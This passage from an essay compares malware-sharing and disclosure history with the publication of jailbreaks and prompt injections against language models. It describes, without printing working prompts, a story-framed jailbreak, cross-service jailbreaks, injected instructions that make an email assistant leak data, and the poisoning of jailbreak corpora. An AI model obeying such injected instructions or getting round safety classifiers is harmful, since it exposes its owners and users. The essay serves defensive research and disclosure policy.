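The leak of Zeus's source code gave other malware authors material to work with. ROOTCON's *Zeus God Of All Cyber Theft*, a set of conference slides, credits the leak with improvements to several programs, including a rival kit called SpyEye. But Zeus's author had reportedly sold the code to SpyEye's author in 2010, so SpyEye's improvements may not have depended on the leak.

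### The Mirai release

Mirai provides stronger evidence that releasing code can lead to attacks. It infected internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of common passwords, then used the devices to flood websites with traffic. Someone published its source code on 30 September 2016, two months after Mirai first appeared.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked the botnet after Mirai's source code was released. They identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that several people were running botnets. Some of these botnets attacked each other's servers. Between November and February, the researchers found 48 new sets of usernames and passwords in Mirai variants, and some variants exploited a flaw in home routers that the original had not used.

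Three weeks after the release, a newer Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. By one measure this botnet became the largest of all. The researchers saw no sign that its operators were developing the code, so the published version was apparently good enough.

According to *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018), similar malware such as Gafgyt and Tsunami was already available, but Mirai could infect far more devices and offered more ways to attack. Without the release, some of the new operators would probably have run weaker botnets, and others might not have started. Mirai's creators might also have carried out more large attacks themselves. Their original botnet had already hit the security journalist Brian Krebs's website with the largest attack the site had ever recorded.

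The release increased the number of botnets more clearly than the number of infected devices. Mirai had infected between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September, before the release. The total peaked at 600,000 in late November, when variants began exploiting the router flaw, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. Botnet operators were competing for many of the same vulnerable devices, and network companies were fixing some of those devices.

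Counting variants can exaggerate how many people used the code. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Fortinet had traced four later botnets, Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni, to a single author.

Availability probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. Criminals could already buy Zeus before its code leaked, while few people seem to have had Mirai before its code was published.

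VX Heavens offered viruses, source code and articles about virus writing to anyone, and vx-underground now does the same on a larger scale. Open archives like these make it easier to find a program years after its release, when the original links have stopped working. This helps defenders and students as well as attackers. The archives' effect is even harder to isolate than that of a leak, because much of what they hold has already circulated elsewhere.

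### Published hacking tools

Security researchers also publish tools for breaking into systems so that companies can test their defences. Critics say this gives criminals free software they would otherwise have to develop. Supporters say it trains defenders and lets them prepare for new techniques. Litvak (2020), in *Advanced Pasta Threat*, observed that the two sides had argued for years with very little evidence.

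Litvak, who worked at the security firm Intezer, turned dozens of published code libraries into searchable patterns and looked for them in the firm's malware database. His conference abstract, *The OST map*, describes the database as holding millions of samples. He combined the matches with published reports to map which groups used which tools. The map covered 129 tools, according to Information Security Buzz (2020), and their users ranged from minor criminal gangs to hackers working for governments.

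Another firm, Recorded Future, counted more than 10,000 servers that attackers used to control malware in 2020, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. About a quarter ran one of two security testing tools, with 1,441 using Cobalt Strike and 1,122 using Metasploit. Some of these servers may have belonged to legitimate testers, for whom both tools are made.

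Attackers clearly find published tools useful, but these numbers don't measure how many attacks would have failed without them. A government hacking group could probably have written its own tools, given time, while a minor gang might have had to buy them or give up.

Cobalt Strike is sold commercially rather than shared openly. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes how attackers buy such software, steal it or crack trial versions. Charging for a tool and restricting its sale may keep out casual users, but in 2020 Cobalt Strike was still at least as popular with attackers as a free alternative.

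Reuse can also help defenders, because copied code can expose the attacker using it. Litvak proposed detecting malware by the published code inside it, because attackers find code harder to disguise than text. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* describes how Intezer searched for programs containing a public library called MemoryModule. Intezer found many tools belonging to the Lazarus hacking group that almost no antivirus product had detected.

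Litvak therefore advised researchers who release such tools to make them either difficult to use or easy to recognise, according to *malware gangs love open source* (2020). The second suggestion could suit published jailbreaks. If a prompt contained an unusual phrase, developers could search their logs for anyone who had pasted it unchanged. An attacker who noticed the phrase could remove it, so this would mainly catch careless users.

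### Can anyone know what publication caused?

Antivirus researchers faced a related decision when they thought of an attack that nobody had yet used. In *Future Threats*, Aycock, who had taught the virus-writing course at Calgary, and Maurushat, a legal academic, considered whether researchers should publish such ideas (Aycock and Maurushat, 2007). They assumed that the researcher would publish a description but no working code.

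Their analysis compares the researcher's choice with what attackers do afterwards. Its main outcomes are these:

| | Attackers never use the idea | Attackers think of it themselves | Attackers learn it from the publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher publishes | No effect | Defenders had a chance to prepare | Publication helped the attackers |
| Researcher stays silent | No effect | Defenders are caught unprepared | Impossible |

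A researcher can't tell in advance which column will apply, and Aycock and Maurushat add that it is usually impossible to tell afterwards. Even if attackers appear to have used a publication, nobody can know whether they would have had the idea anyway. Aycock and Maurushat knew of no good empirical study of the question.

They are right about most individual cases, including AIS. But researchers can still look for an effect across many attackers, as the later Zeus study did. If publication had drawn in many new criminals, more botnets should have appeared afterwards. Researchers can use this method to check whether the predicted increase happened, but not to identify which attackers a publication helped.

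Aycock and Maurushat suggest that researchers should instead consider whether attackers already have the means to use an idea. One of their examples was spam that imitates messages saved on an infected computer. Criminals could have sent this immediately, so users needed protection soon. Another was an attack that required a botnet of a million machines, which few criminals had in 2007, so there was time to discuss it safely. They favour publication in both cases, so the distinction may help a researcher decide how urgently to act, but not whether to publish.

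Aycock and Maurushat's best argument is that a researcher who stays silent leaves users exposed if an attacker later has the same idea. But a private warning to antivirus companies, which they list as an option, would also give those companies time to prepare, without telling everyone. They also count a talk at an antivirus conference as limited disclosure, because most of the audience would be legitimate researchers. Their case for "publishing" is therefore more cautious than it first appears, and it doesn't justify posting working source code on an open board.

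Security researchers disagreed about this partly because they came from different fields. Aycock and Maurushat recall that cryptographers gave Xiaoyun Wang a standing ovation in 2004 for presenting attacks on widely used hash functions. Antivirus audiences were more likely to ask a speaker, "Aren't you just giving the virus writers ideas?"

### Laws on supply and possession

Bulgaria had no law against writing or spreading viruses in 1991, and few countries treated possessing one as a crime. Bontchev didn't want possession banned, because a ban would have stopped antivirus researchers from exchanging samples.

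Britain later made the offence depend on a person's intentions and beliefs. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, added in 2006, made it a crime to make or supply an "article" intending someone to use it for hacking or for damaging computer systems, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. It was also a crime to obtain an article in order to supply it for such use. Obtaining one for your own hacking became a crime only with the *Serious Crime Act 2015*.

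The current version, headed *Computer misuse offences*, carries a sentence of up to two years in prison. It has no research exemption, but a researcher who sends a virus to a trusted colleague for analysis doesn't need one, because neither intends or expects a crime. Possession alone isn't an offence under the section.

Open publication is harder to judge. Someone who offers virus code to a thousand unknown callers may well believe that a few will misuse it, but the section doesn't specify how probable misuse must be to count as "likely". A supplier who checks who receives the code has a good reason to believe that the recipients will use it lawfully.

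The section could apply to some jailbreaks, since an "article" includes any data in electronic form. A person might commit an offence by publishing a prompt that gets a model to help break into computers, if they believed criminals were likely to use it for that. Because the section deals with crimes against computers, it would probably not cover a prompt that only unlocked advice about chemical weapons.

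Aycock and Maurushat were more worried about European law. A 2005 EU decision on cyberattacks required member states to criminalise aiding such attacks, with no exception for security research. They thought governments were unlikely to prosecute genuine researchers, and that if they did, courts would probably protect the researchers on free-speech grounds. But they recognised that this would do little to reassure a researcher who wanted to avoid court altogether. People who ran open archives had more reason to worry. Ukrainian police seized the server of one such archive, VX Heavens, in 2012.

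A research exemption would also have to define who counts as a researcher. Aycock and Maurushat found this problem in copyright law, where research exceptions clearly covered universities, less clearly covered antivirus companies, and left out hackers who tested systems without permission. An exemption written for institutions would not protect hobbyists who publish jailbreaks.

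## How did malware sharing change when samples ran into the millions?

CARO's members could swap viruses at meetings because they had only a few thousand. Fifteen years later, there were far too many to share that way. Shadowserver, a non-profit that collects malware to track botnets, saved its first file in May 2005 and its millionth in May 2007. In Shadowserver's *One Billion Binaries* (2018), a staff member recalls expecting the second million to take another year. It took two months, and by the end of October the collection held seven million files. It passed 100 million in 2011 and a billion in December 2018.

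Many of these files were probably slight variants of one another, but an antivirus company can't know that until it has obtained and examined them. Companies therefore automated the exchange.

### Feeds between companies

In *MUTE*, Wolf (2012) recalled being confused as a newcomer to the industry when a competitor sent over a new virus. Wolf's boss explained that no company could always find new viruses first. Wolf later decided which files the German company Avira would share, and with whom.

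Companies at first typically exchanged samples through encryption scripts and closed mailing lists, according to Ducklin in *Google Virus Total leaks list of spooky email addresses*. As the volume grew, some packed each day's malware into one huge archive for their partners to download. According to G DATA's *A modern Sample Exchange System* (2020), a partner couldn't see what an archive contained until it had downloaded and unpacked it, which could take several hours and sometimes failed. Much of the content then turned out to be files the partner already had.

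A central hub would have reduced this duplication. If 20 companies all exchange files directly, they need 190 connections, but with a hub they need only 20. The industry discussed the idea for years without finding a workable version. Wolf blamed politics and the cost of hardware to store a growing number of files.

Wolf and four others in the industry then built a hub for malicious web addresses instead, called MUTE (Malware URL Tracking and Exchange), and started running it in October 2011. Web addresses take up almost no space and defenders need them quickly, so members benefited from receiving new ones in real time. When Wolf wrote, several companies were testing the system and none had raised political objections. Politics might stop AI companies from building a similar hub for jailbreak prompts, but storage needs wouldn't, because a prompt is also a small piece of text.

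G DATA, another German antivirus company, kept direct exchange between companies but made it more selective. Its system works in four steps:

1. The supplier assigns each sample to one or more sets, and each partner can see only its own set.
2. The partner logs in and asks for a list of recent samples, such as those from the past hour.
3. The supplier's server returns a digital token for each sample, containing its hash, its size, the type of computer it attacks, the partner's username and an expiry time.
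4. The partner compares the hashes with its own collection and sends back the tokens for the files it wants. The server checks that each token is genuine and current, then releases the file.

G DATA published the software under the MIT licence, so anyone can run a similar exchange. They still have to find partners who will trust them with malware.

### VirusTotal

VirusTotal opened in 2004 and has belonged to Google since 2012. Anyone can upload a suspicious file, even anonymously. The site checks the file with more than 70 antivirus scanners and website blocklists and shows the user the results. It also shares them with the companies that supply the scanners, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. Those companies can download new samples, including ones their own products missed, and paying customers can search the whole collection and download files from it.

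VirusTotal therefore lets strangers submit malware but not download it. 0DIN does roughly the reverse with jailbreaks, vetting the records but not the people who download them.

In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced these levels of access:

| Level | Intended users | Main features | Yearly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Individual researchers, academics and teachers | Scanning files and web addresses | Free |
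| Contributor | Companies that supply a scanner | A "feed of blindspots", presumably malware their scanner missed, and discounts | From nothing |
| Lite | Small teams and young companies | Advanced search and file downloads | From $5,000 |
| Duet | Large organisations | All features, at high volume | Depends on size and contribution |

VirusTotal doesn't list file downloads among the free level's features, so an academic who needs samples may have to pay or look elsewhere, though the company said it wanted to improve academics' access to its advanced features.

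### The option not to share

Until early 2008, people who uploaded a file to VirusTotal could tell it not to distribute the file. This option helped people whose files contained private information, but it also let malware writers test new programs against scanners without giving antivirus companies a copy. The security blogger Danchev reported in April 2008 that a malware kit called Shark had a VirusTotal check built in.

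VirusTotal removed the option. After that, a malware writer who used the site risked giving the new program to the companies it was meant to evade.

Some criminals turned to private testing tools. One that Danchev described combined 19 antivirus products on the user's own computer. In MyBroadband's *Cyber-crooks developing testing tools* (2008), a manager at the antivirus company Panda Security noted that interest in such tools surged around the time VirusTotal removed the option. Similar tools had existed earlier, so the removal probably didn't create the market, but it did stop VirusTotal from providing private testing for free.

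The rule was harder on companies with confidential files. Since the first Microsoft Word virus appeared in 1995, many malicious files have been ordinary documents with harmful code added, and they can contain the owner's letters or accounts. Ducklin explains that blanking out the private text isn't a reliable fix, because some malware hides its own data there and stops working without it. Help Net Security's *VirusTotal leaked data of 5,600 registered users* (2023) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency has warned organisations against uploading files automatically, because the files may contain confidential information.

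VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a compromise that the company now sells. A customer can have a file analysed without sharing it, and VirusTotal usually deletes the file after 24 hours. The customer's report leaves out the antivirus companies' verdicts, which a malware writer would most want to see. A public service that tested prompts against several companies' safeguard classifiers would need a similar rule, or attackers could use it to perfect their jailbreaks.

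### Contribute a scanner or lose the verdicts

By 2016 some newer security companies were using the verdicts of older companies' scanners without contributing their own. In May, VirusTotal announced in *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) that scanner makers would have to add their scanners to the public site to keep receiving other scanners' verdicts through VirusTotal's automated service. New scanners would also need a certification or independent reviews that followed AMTSO's testing practices.

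Older companies had pressed for the change. Raimund Genes of Trend Micro called free use of the verdicts "a shortcut" in *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (Reuters, in Arab News, 2016). Andreas Marx of AV-Test said some newer companies secretly relied on this data while advertising themselves as more advanced than the companies that supplied it. But he also expected their products to detect less malware without it, leaving their customers worse protected.

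Some of the newer companies objected because they didn't want to reveal their verdicts to competitors. Others said VirusTotal's system couldn't accommodate their products, which detected malware by watching how a program behaved. Tomer Weingarten, head of SentinelOne, said the company had been willing to contribute but VirusTotal "didn't have a way for us". His colleague Scott Gainey suggested in Silicon UK's *VirusTotal Policy Change Sparks Battle Between Security’s ‘Old Guard’ And New Generation* that VirusTotal had given in to pressure from older competitors.

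The technical objection had some force, but at least one company overcame it. Menn (2016) reported in *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative* that by August, CrowdStrike had worked with VirusTotal to add part of its system. SentinelOne and Cylance, another newer company, stayed out.

Cylance's chief executive pointed out that companies outside the scheme could still get malware samples from VirusTotal. The rule restricted only access to other companies' opinions about the samples, so it did not keep malware from people who might misuse it. It was meant to stop companies from benefiting without contributing.

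The Sofia bulletin board asked for new malware, which gave people a reason to write it. VirusTotal avoided this by asking for a scanner instead. A jailbreak exchange could do the same by accepting test results or classifier verdicts as contributions, rather than requiring new attacks.

### Harmless files that scanners flagged

Companies that copied each other's verdicts also copied the mistakes. *On the way to better testing*, published on antivirus company Kaspersky's Securelist site, attributes the copying partly to cheap product tests. Magazines liked tests with large numbers of files, sometimes a million. Testers couldn't examine them all, so they classified many by how many scanners flagged them. A company that correctly ignored a harmless file could lose marks if its rivals had flagged it.

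A German computer magazine demonstrated the copying in 2009. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Kaspersky repeated the experiment for journalists in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added a false detection for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Ten days later, other companies had flagged the same ten files, with up to 14 companies involved.

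Kaspersky acknowledged that some of those companies may have reached the wrong verdict by themselves, because scanners that look for suspicious features sometimes flag harmless programs. The ten files without a false detection were the natural comparison, but Kaspersky's account doesn't give their results. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) adds that several companies flagged only one or two of the files. A company that copied every Kaspersky verdict would have flagged all ten files that Kaspersky had falsely flagged, so probably fewer than 14 companies did so.

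Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, ran a similar test without planting a false verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory slightly modified harmless files and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files, and a week later half of all the products did, although Dr.Web never had.

This also matters for research, because scientists often use VirusTotal's verdicts to label their data. *RS-Del* (2023), a paper on making malware classifiers more robust, labeled files in one dataset as malicious if at least 40 products flagged them and harmless if none did. Forty verdicts are weaker evidence if some companies copied others. The method also discards files flagged by between one and 39 products, which are likely to be the hardest to classify.

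### Deliberate poisoning

In November 2012 an unknown party exploited the copying to do damage, tricking Kaspersky's systems into classifying files from the gaming platform Steam and the internet companies Tencent and Mail.ru as malicious.

Next, on 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a printer installer and two other legitimate programs, affecting hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the error within eight hours. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, traced it to hundreds of harmless files that someone had sent in the day before. The files contained fragments of antivirus companies' own detection patterns, which misled Microsoft's automated system.

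The files also spread beyond Microsoft. Batchelder and Jia (2013) reported in the slides for their talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, that two specially made files had got into the collection AV-Test used to test products that August. Antivirus companies had passed the files to shared collections, and testers trusted files from antivirus companies.

Microsoft responded by asking partners to state where their samples came from. It also stopped its automated system from giving weight to other companies' detections, and set up a working group with them. Antivirus companies met privately in Berlin that October to exchange information, according to Kaspersky Lab (2015).

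In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of spending more than ten years tricking rivals into flagging harmless files, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They also alleged that its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks to punish rivals for copying the company's work. Kaspersky denied running such a campaign and pointed out that it had also been a victim. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the Microsoft attack. An executive at the antivirus company Avast, which had also received altered files, had earlier said he suspected malware writers who wanted to have some fun.

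Nobody has publicly established who carried out the later attacks, and the 2010 experiment doesn't settle the question. It gave Kaspersky a known grievance, but Kaspersky had announced the results and handed the files to journalists, which a saboteur would not normally do.

VirusTotal responded by collecting information about harmless files as well. VirusTotal (2015) asked large software companies to identify their own programs, so that it could mark them as trusted and alert any antivirus company that flagged one. The effort corrected more than 6,000 mistaken detections in its first week, using only Microsoft's files.

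Someone could poison a shared jailbreak corpus in much the same way. If they submitted ordinary baking questions labelled as successful attacks on Crumb, a classifier trained on them might start blocking questions from the bakery's customers. The compilers could reduce the risk by recording who supplied each prompt, rerunning a sample of the attacks, and checking each new version of the classifier against a large set of harmless questions.

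### The customer list leaks

On 29 June 2023, a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a list of the site's paying customers to VirusTotal itself. Like any other upload, it became available to partners and paying customers. Some of these customers had set up automatic searches for files mentioning their own web domains, so they received an alert and reported the file. VirusTotal removed it within an hour.

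The list had about 5,600 entries. According to VirusTotal's *Apology and Update on Recent Accidental Data Exposure* (2023), it contained company names, customer group names and the email addresses of group administrators. Ducklin, drawing on press reports, says the organisations affected included the NSA, the FBI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and government ministries in many other countries.

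The file was available to vetted users for one hour. VirusTotal emphasised that anonymous and free users could not have downloaded it, but the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported on its contents, so somebody with access had presumably passed it on.

No malware escaped, and the information was mostly useful for sending convincing fraudulent emails. But the incident shows a risk of vetted access. The keeper of a restricted collection needs to know who its users are, and a list of people who study dangerous material is worth stealing. The keeper of a gated jailbreak dataset would have a similar list, so they should collect only the details needed for vetting and store them separately from the prompts.

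### Research data without working malware

Academic researchers wanted large public datasets for comparing malware classifiers. Open archives could supply live samples, but a university or company would have taken a considerable risk by publishing millions of working malicious programs under its own name. Researchers found several ways to avoid this risk.

*EMBER* (2018) published measurements, called features, from 1.1 million Windows programs instead of the programs themselves. The training set covered 900,000 programs, split evenly among malicious, harmless and unlabeled, and the test set covered 200,000, split evenly between malicious and harmless. According to *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021), a record in a later version contains the file's hashes, information about its structure, the outside functions it uses, statistics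 on the text inside it, and a count of how often each byte value occurs. Nobody can rebuild the program from this information.

A researcher can train a classifier on such records immediately. *EMBER* also released the code that produced them, so others could add new files in the same format. The approach worked well enough that *EMBER2024* (2025) repeated it with more than 3.2 million files.

However, researchers need the original programs to take a new measurement or to run a classifier that reads the whole program. *EMBER* reported that its own classifier did better than MalConv, which reads the whole program, but an outsider would have needed the original programs to repeat the comparison.

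Researchers can use hashes to partly rebuild a dataset whose files weren't released. *RS-Del* did this with a dataset from earlier work, using the hashes of the malicious programs to find and download the files from VirusShare, a public malware repository. For harmless programs, it used files from a virtual machine, on the assumption that they were safe. The rebuilt dataset resembled the original but didn't match it exactly, so small differences between the old and new results might have come from the data.

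Researchers at the security firms Sophos and FireEye published features of nearly 20 million files, along with about 10 million disarmed malware samples, in *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020). They disarmed each sample by setting two fields in its header to zero. Windows needs these fields to identify the type of program, so it won't run the altered file, but researchers can still study almost all of the code.

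Disarming the files prevents accidents better than deliberate misuse, because someone with enough skill could repair them. It also makes them less useful for some experiments. Researchers can't run a disarmed program to observe its behaviour. If every malicious file has zeros in the same two places and the harmless files don't, a classifier trained on whole files can get a perfect score just by detecting the zeros. Researchers can avoid this by altering the harmless files in the same way.

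Jailbreak researchers could publish features too, such as a prompt's length, language and tactic, or a language model's numerical representation of it. They would need to test the numerical representations before release, because these can sometimes reveal much of the original text.

### Access by application

Other researchers shared complete files but restricted who could have them. AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps at the University of Luxembourg, started with about three million apps and has grown to more than 20 million. Most are harmless, and each comes with antivirus verdicts from VirusTotal. Researchers apply through their university or research institute and agree not to pass the apps on.

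People who are accepted lose very little, since they can run the apps, take new measurements and repeat other people's experiments on the same files. The restriction hurts people without an institution, such as the hobbyists who find many jailbreaks.

The Android Malware Genome Project was much smaller. Yajin Zhou and Xuxian Jiang of North Carolina State University collected 1,260 malicious apps from 49 families (groups of closely related programs) and began sharing them in 2012 with researchers whose identities they had checked. They stopped sharing the collection at the end of 2015, citing limited resources and the graduation of the students who had worked on the project. They didn't mention any misuse.

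By then a German research group had included the apps in a larger collection called Drebin, which it also shared on application. The samples therefore remained available after Zhou and Jiang stopped sharing them. This helped science, but it also meant that Zhou and Jiang no longer decided who could have the samples. A university that offers vetted access to a jailbreak corpus should decide at the start who will answer requests after the students leave.

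### Safe and honest experiments

Researchers with good samples can still run poor experiments. In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues reviewed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware or on records of its behaviour. They looked for correct data, clear descriptions, realistic conditions and protection for outsiders. At least nine papers had serious problems with the correctness of their data. Papers at leading conferences had most of the same faults as the others.

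Of the 28 papers for which safety was relevant, 71% didn't mention any measures to stop the malware from harming other people's computers. Reviewers had no way to know whether the researchers had taken precautions without describing them.

Complete isolation can keep researchers from seeing what malware does, because much of it does nothing interesting until it contacts its controller. Rossow and colleagues therefore recommend considering internet access and then limiting the harm. At a minimum, they want researchers to redirect spam and attempted infections to a safe destination, and to block attacks that flood other computers with traffic.

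Their advice on data would suit jailbreak research almost unchanged:

- **Remove harmless items from the malicious set.** More than half of the nine papers to which this applied may have counted harmless programs as malware, because their authors took files from public analysis sites and assumed that everything there was malicious.
- **Balance the families.** One family can produce thousands of slightly different files and dominate a dataset. The median paper covered only eight families.
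- **Keep families apart when testing for new threats.** If variants of one program appear in both the training and test data, a classifier can score well without being able to detect anything new. None of the eight relevant papers discussed this.
- **Identify the samples.** Only 11% of the papers listed exactly which ones they had used.

A jailbreak corpus with 10,000 prompts might contain only 20 templates, each wrapped around 500 requests. If researchers split the prompts at random into training and test sets, every template will appear in the training set, so they should reserve some templates for the test set. They could also publish a list of hashes to identify the prompts.

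### Export controls

Governments created another obstacle to sharing in December 2013. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some forty countries to control exports of weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses. Its members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software designed to evade a computer's defences and then extract data or take control. They were responding to reports that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments.

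The new rules covered systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They didn't cover the software itself, so a malware sample wasn't automatically a controlled item. Security researchers feared that the controls on technical knowledge would include the details they exchanged when analysing an attack. A researcher might then need a government licence to explain a newly discovered flaw to a foreign colleague, and the attack could be over before the licence arrived.

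The Arrangement has no legal force in a member country until that country writes it into national law. When the US government proposed a strict version in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that it withdrew the proposal and asked the other members to renegotiate.

The rules also exempted information already in the public domain. A researcher could therefore post the details of an attack publicly without a licence, but might need one to send the same details privately to a few trusted people abroad. This gave cautious researchers a legal reason to publish the details, even though that was more dangerous than sharing them privately.

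In December 2017 the members exempted technical information that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both exemptions cover communication with those responsible for fixing a flaw, dealing with an attack, or coordinating that work. They clearly protect a researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign software company, but it is less clear whether they protect one who shares the same information with a foreign university for an experiment, because the university isn't responsible for fixing the flaw.

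## Is a jailbreak more like a malware sample or a software flaw?

Antivirus companies often pass new malware samples to each other within hours so that each can protect its own customers. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells only its maker until there is a fix. A researcher with a new jailbreak could follow either custom, but sending it to fifty defenders the same day would be reckless if jailbreaks are more like unfixed flaws than malware.

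Neither the custom for sharing malware samples nor the one for disclosing software flaws involves posting a working attack for anyone to download. Antivirus companies shared samples widely, but mostly with people they had vetted or had contracts with, so their practice isn't an argument for an open jailbreak corpus.

The comparison is awkward because malware often exploits a flaw, just as the lighthouse-keeper prompt exploits Crumb's vulnerability to stories. Blocking that prompt is like adding a signature to a scanner, while training Crumb to recognize harmful requests disguised as stories is like fixing the flaw. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can do more than block individual prompts.

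### Three answers for prompt injection

Bargury (2025), in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, argued that prompt injection can't be fixed. When a developer blocks one prompt, another often appears the same day, and calling the problem "fixed" gives users false confidence. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do whatever the agent could do for its owner, and the developer chose to give it those powers.

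Bargury therefore wants researchers to treat these prompts like malware. Nobody reports each new virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Instead, he says, "We publicly share it, as soon as possible, or rather its hash." He thinks private reports should deal with mistakes in an agent's design.

The mention of the hash weakens the case for publishing prompts, because sharing a hash doesn't give anyone the file. Bargury's better reason for openness is that customers can't judge an agent's risk until they see vivid examples of what an attacker can make it do. But a recorded demonstration could show them that without supplying a reusable prompt.

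Cox agrees that nobody can fix these attacks but concludes that testers should keep them private. Cox describes a model's "adversarial subspace", the set of all inputs that make it fail, in the GlobalDots interview *AI Red Teaming Isn't Enough*. This set exists because a model stores a simplified picture of the world and loses detail. The set is far too large to search, so Cox thinks blocking the attacks that testers happen to find doesn't provide meaningful security. Cox would start with threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong with a particular system and testing for that.

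Cox applies this to publication in *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem* (2025), an article Miessler quotes at length. Cox argues that disclosing successful attacks "does nothing to make anyone safer" and gives attackers a prompt to vary. Cox has also studied attacks that transfer between models, with Niklas Bunzel, in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025).

The number of possible attacks matters less than how long it takes to find one. If an attacker can find a new prompt in five minutes, a published one saves five minutes. If it takes a hundred hours, publication helps attackers a great deal, but blocking the known prompt is also worthwhile because it may force them to start again. Cox can be right about both blocking and publishing only if attackers can vary a blocked prompt with little effort. Sometimes they can, but a classifier trained on variations of one example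 can block most prompts that use the same trick, at least until someone adapts to it.

Miessler asked whether injection prompts are more like zero-days or like modules for the public testing toolkit Metasploit. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Miessler thought this was the best comparison for Cox's side, since security researchers already agree that they shouldn't publish zero-days immediately. But Miessler preferred the Metasploit comparison, partly because defenders who understand an attack can reduce the risk even if they can't remove it. Miessler thought a reduction of 50 to 90% would still be significant.

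Those percentages are illustrative, and the value of such a reduction depends on how much damage one success can do. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. A company facing thousands of petty frauds would still want the filter. If the question is about a nerve agent, one success may be enough, so the company also needs a way to limit repeated attempts, such as closing accounts.

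The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Miessler reports that the professional testers he knows may publish a technique or a category of attack but withhold the exact prompts that worked against customers' systems. Cox would presumably welcome that, though the two sides still disagree about public libraries of general test prompts.

### Where the argument stops applying to jailbreaks

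A company can often make a prompt injection harmless without stopping it. For example, hidden instructions might trick an email assistant into forwarding sales figures. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker (2025) proposes that the application ask the owner to approve every outgoing message. Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, estimates that in about 95% of cases the real flaw is what the application allows the model to do.

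Miessler disagreed in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025), arguing that a weakness is still a vulnerability even if companies have to live with it. Calling it a vulnerability also encourages people to look for designs that avoid it. Companies don't always fix these weaknesses, whatever people call them. Willison noted in *The Summer of Johann* that many of the problems researcher Johann Rehberger had reported to AI companies remained unfixed.

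An approval button is useless against a jailbreak because the person pressing it is the attacker. The answer is often the harmful part, so there may be no later action to block. Jailbreaks are more like the exceptions Thacker allows, such as an AI system that reads security logs and raises alerts. If an attacker makes it miss a real threat, the attack has succeeded. The owner can only improve the model and its filters, and accept some risk.

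In another respect, jailbreaks are easier to stop than prompt injections. A request to forward sales figures is harmless from the owner but malicious from a stranger, so a filter can't judge it by the wording alone. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks for them, and a classifier can look for them in the answer even if the attacker disguised the question. Bargury's premise that there is no fix is therefore weaker for jailbreaks, at least on closed models.

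Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but not all developers agree. They quote Google's view that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Both can be true, since a developer may block one jailbreak quickly and remain vulnerable to others. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). Its work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent also uncovered more than a dozen weaknesses that led to repairs, including new classifier training, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

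CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, has handled jailbreaks the same way. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described one jailbreak that worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and another that worked on seven of them. Both worked across services with almost no change in wording. CERT/CC notified most of the companies seven weeks before publication, but X, the company behind Grok, had only 17 days' notice. The public notice explained both tactics in general terms and left out the full prompts.

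CERT/CC reported that various companies had altered their services, but the only company statement it printed came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack", not "an architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving its safeguards. Readers of the notice therefore couldn't tell which services had fixed what.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have also supported borrowing practices from software-flaw disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They left open how to handle attacks that transfer between models and how to judge the severity of a weakness without knowing where people are using the model.

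### When does publication favour defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against importing conclusions from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI had held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two students at Brown University built their own version of the model, and one of them objected that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

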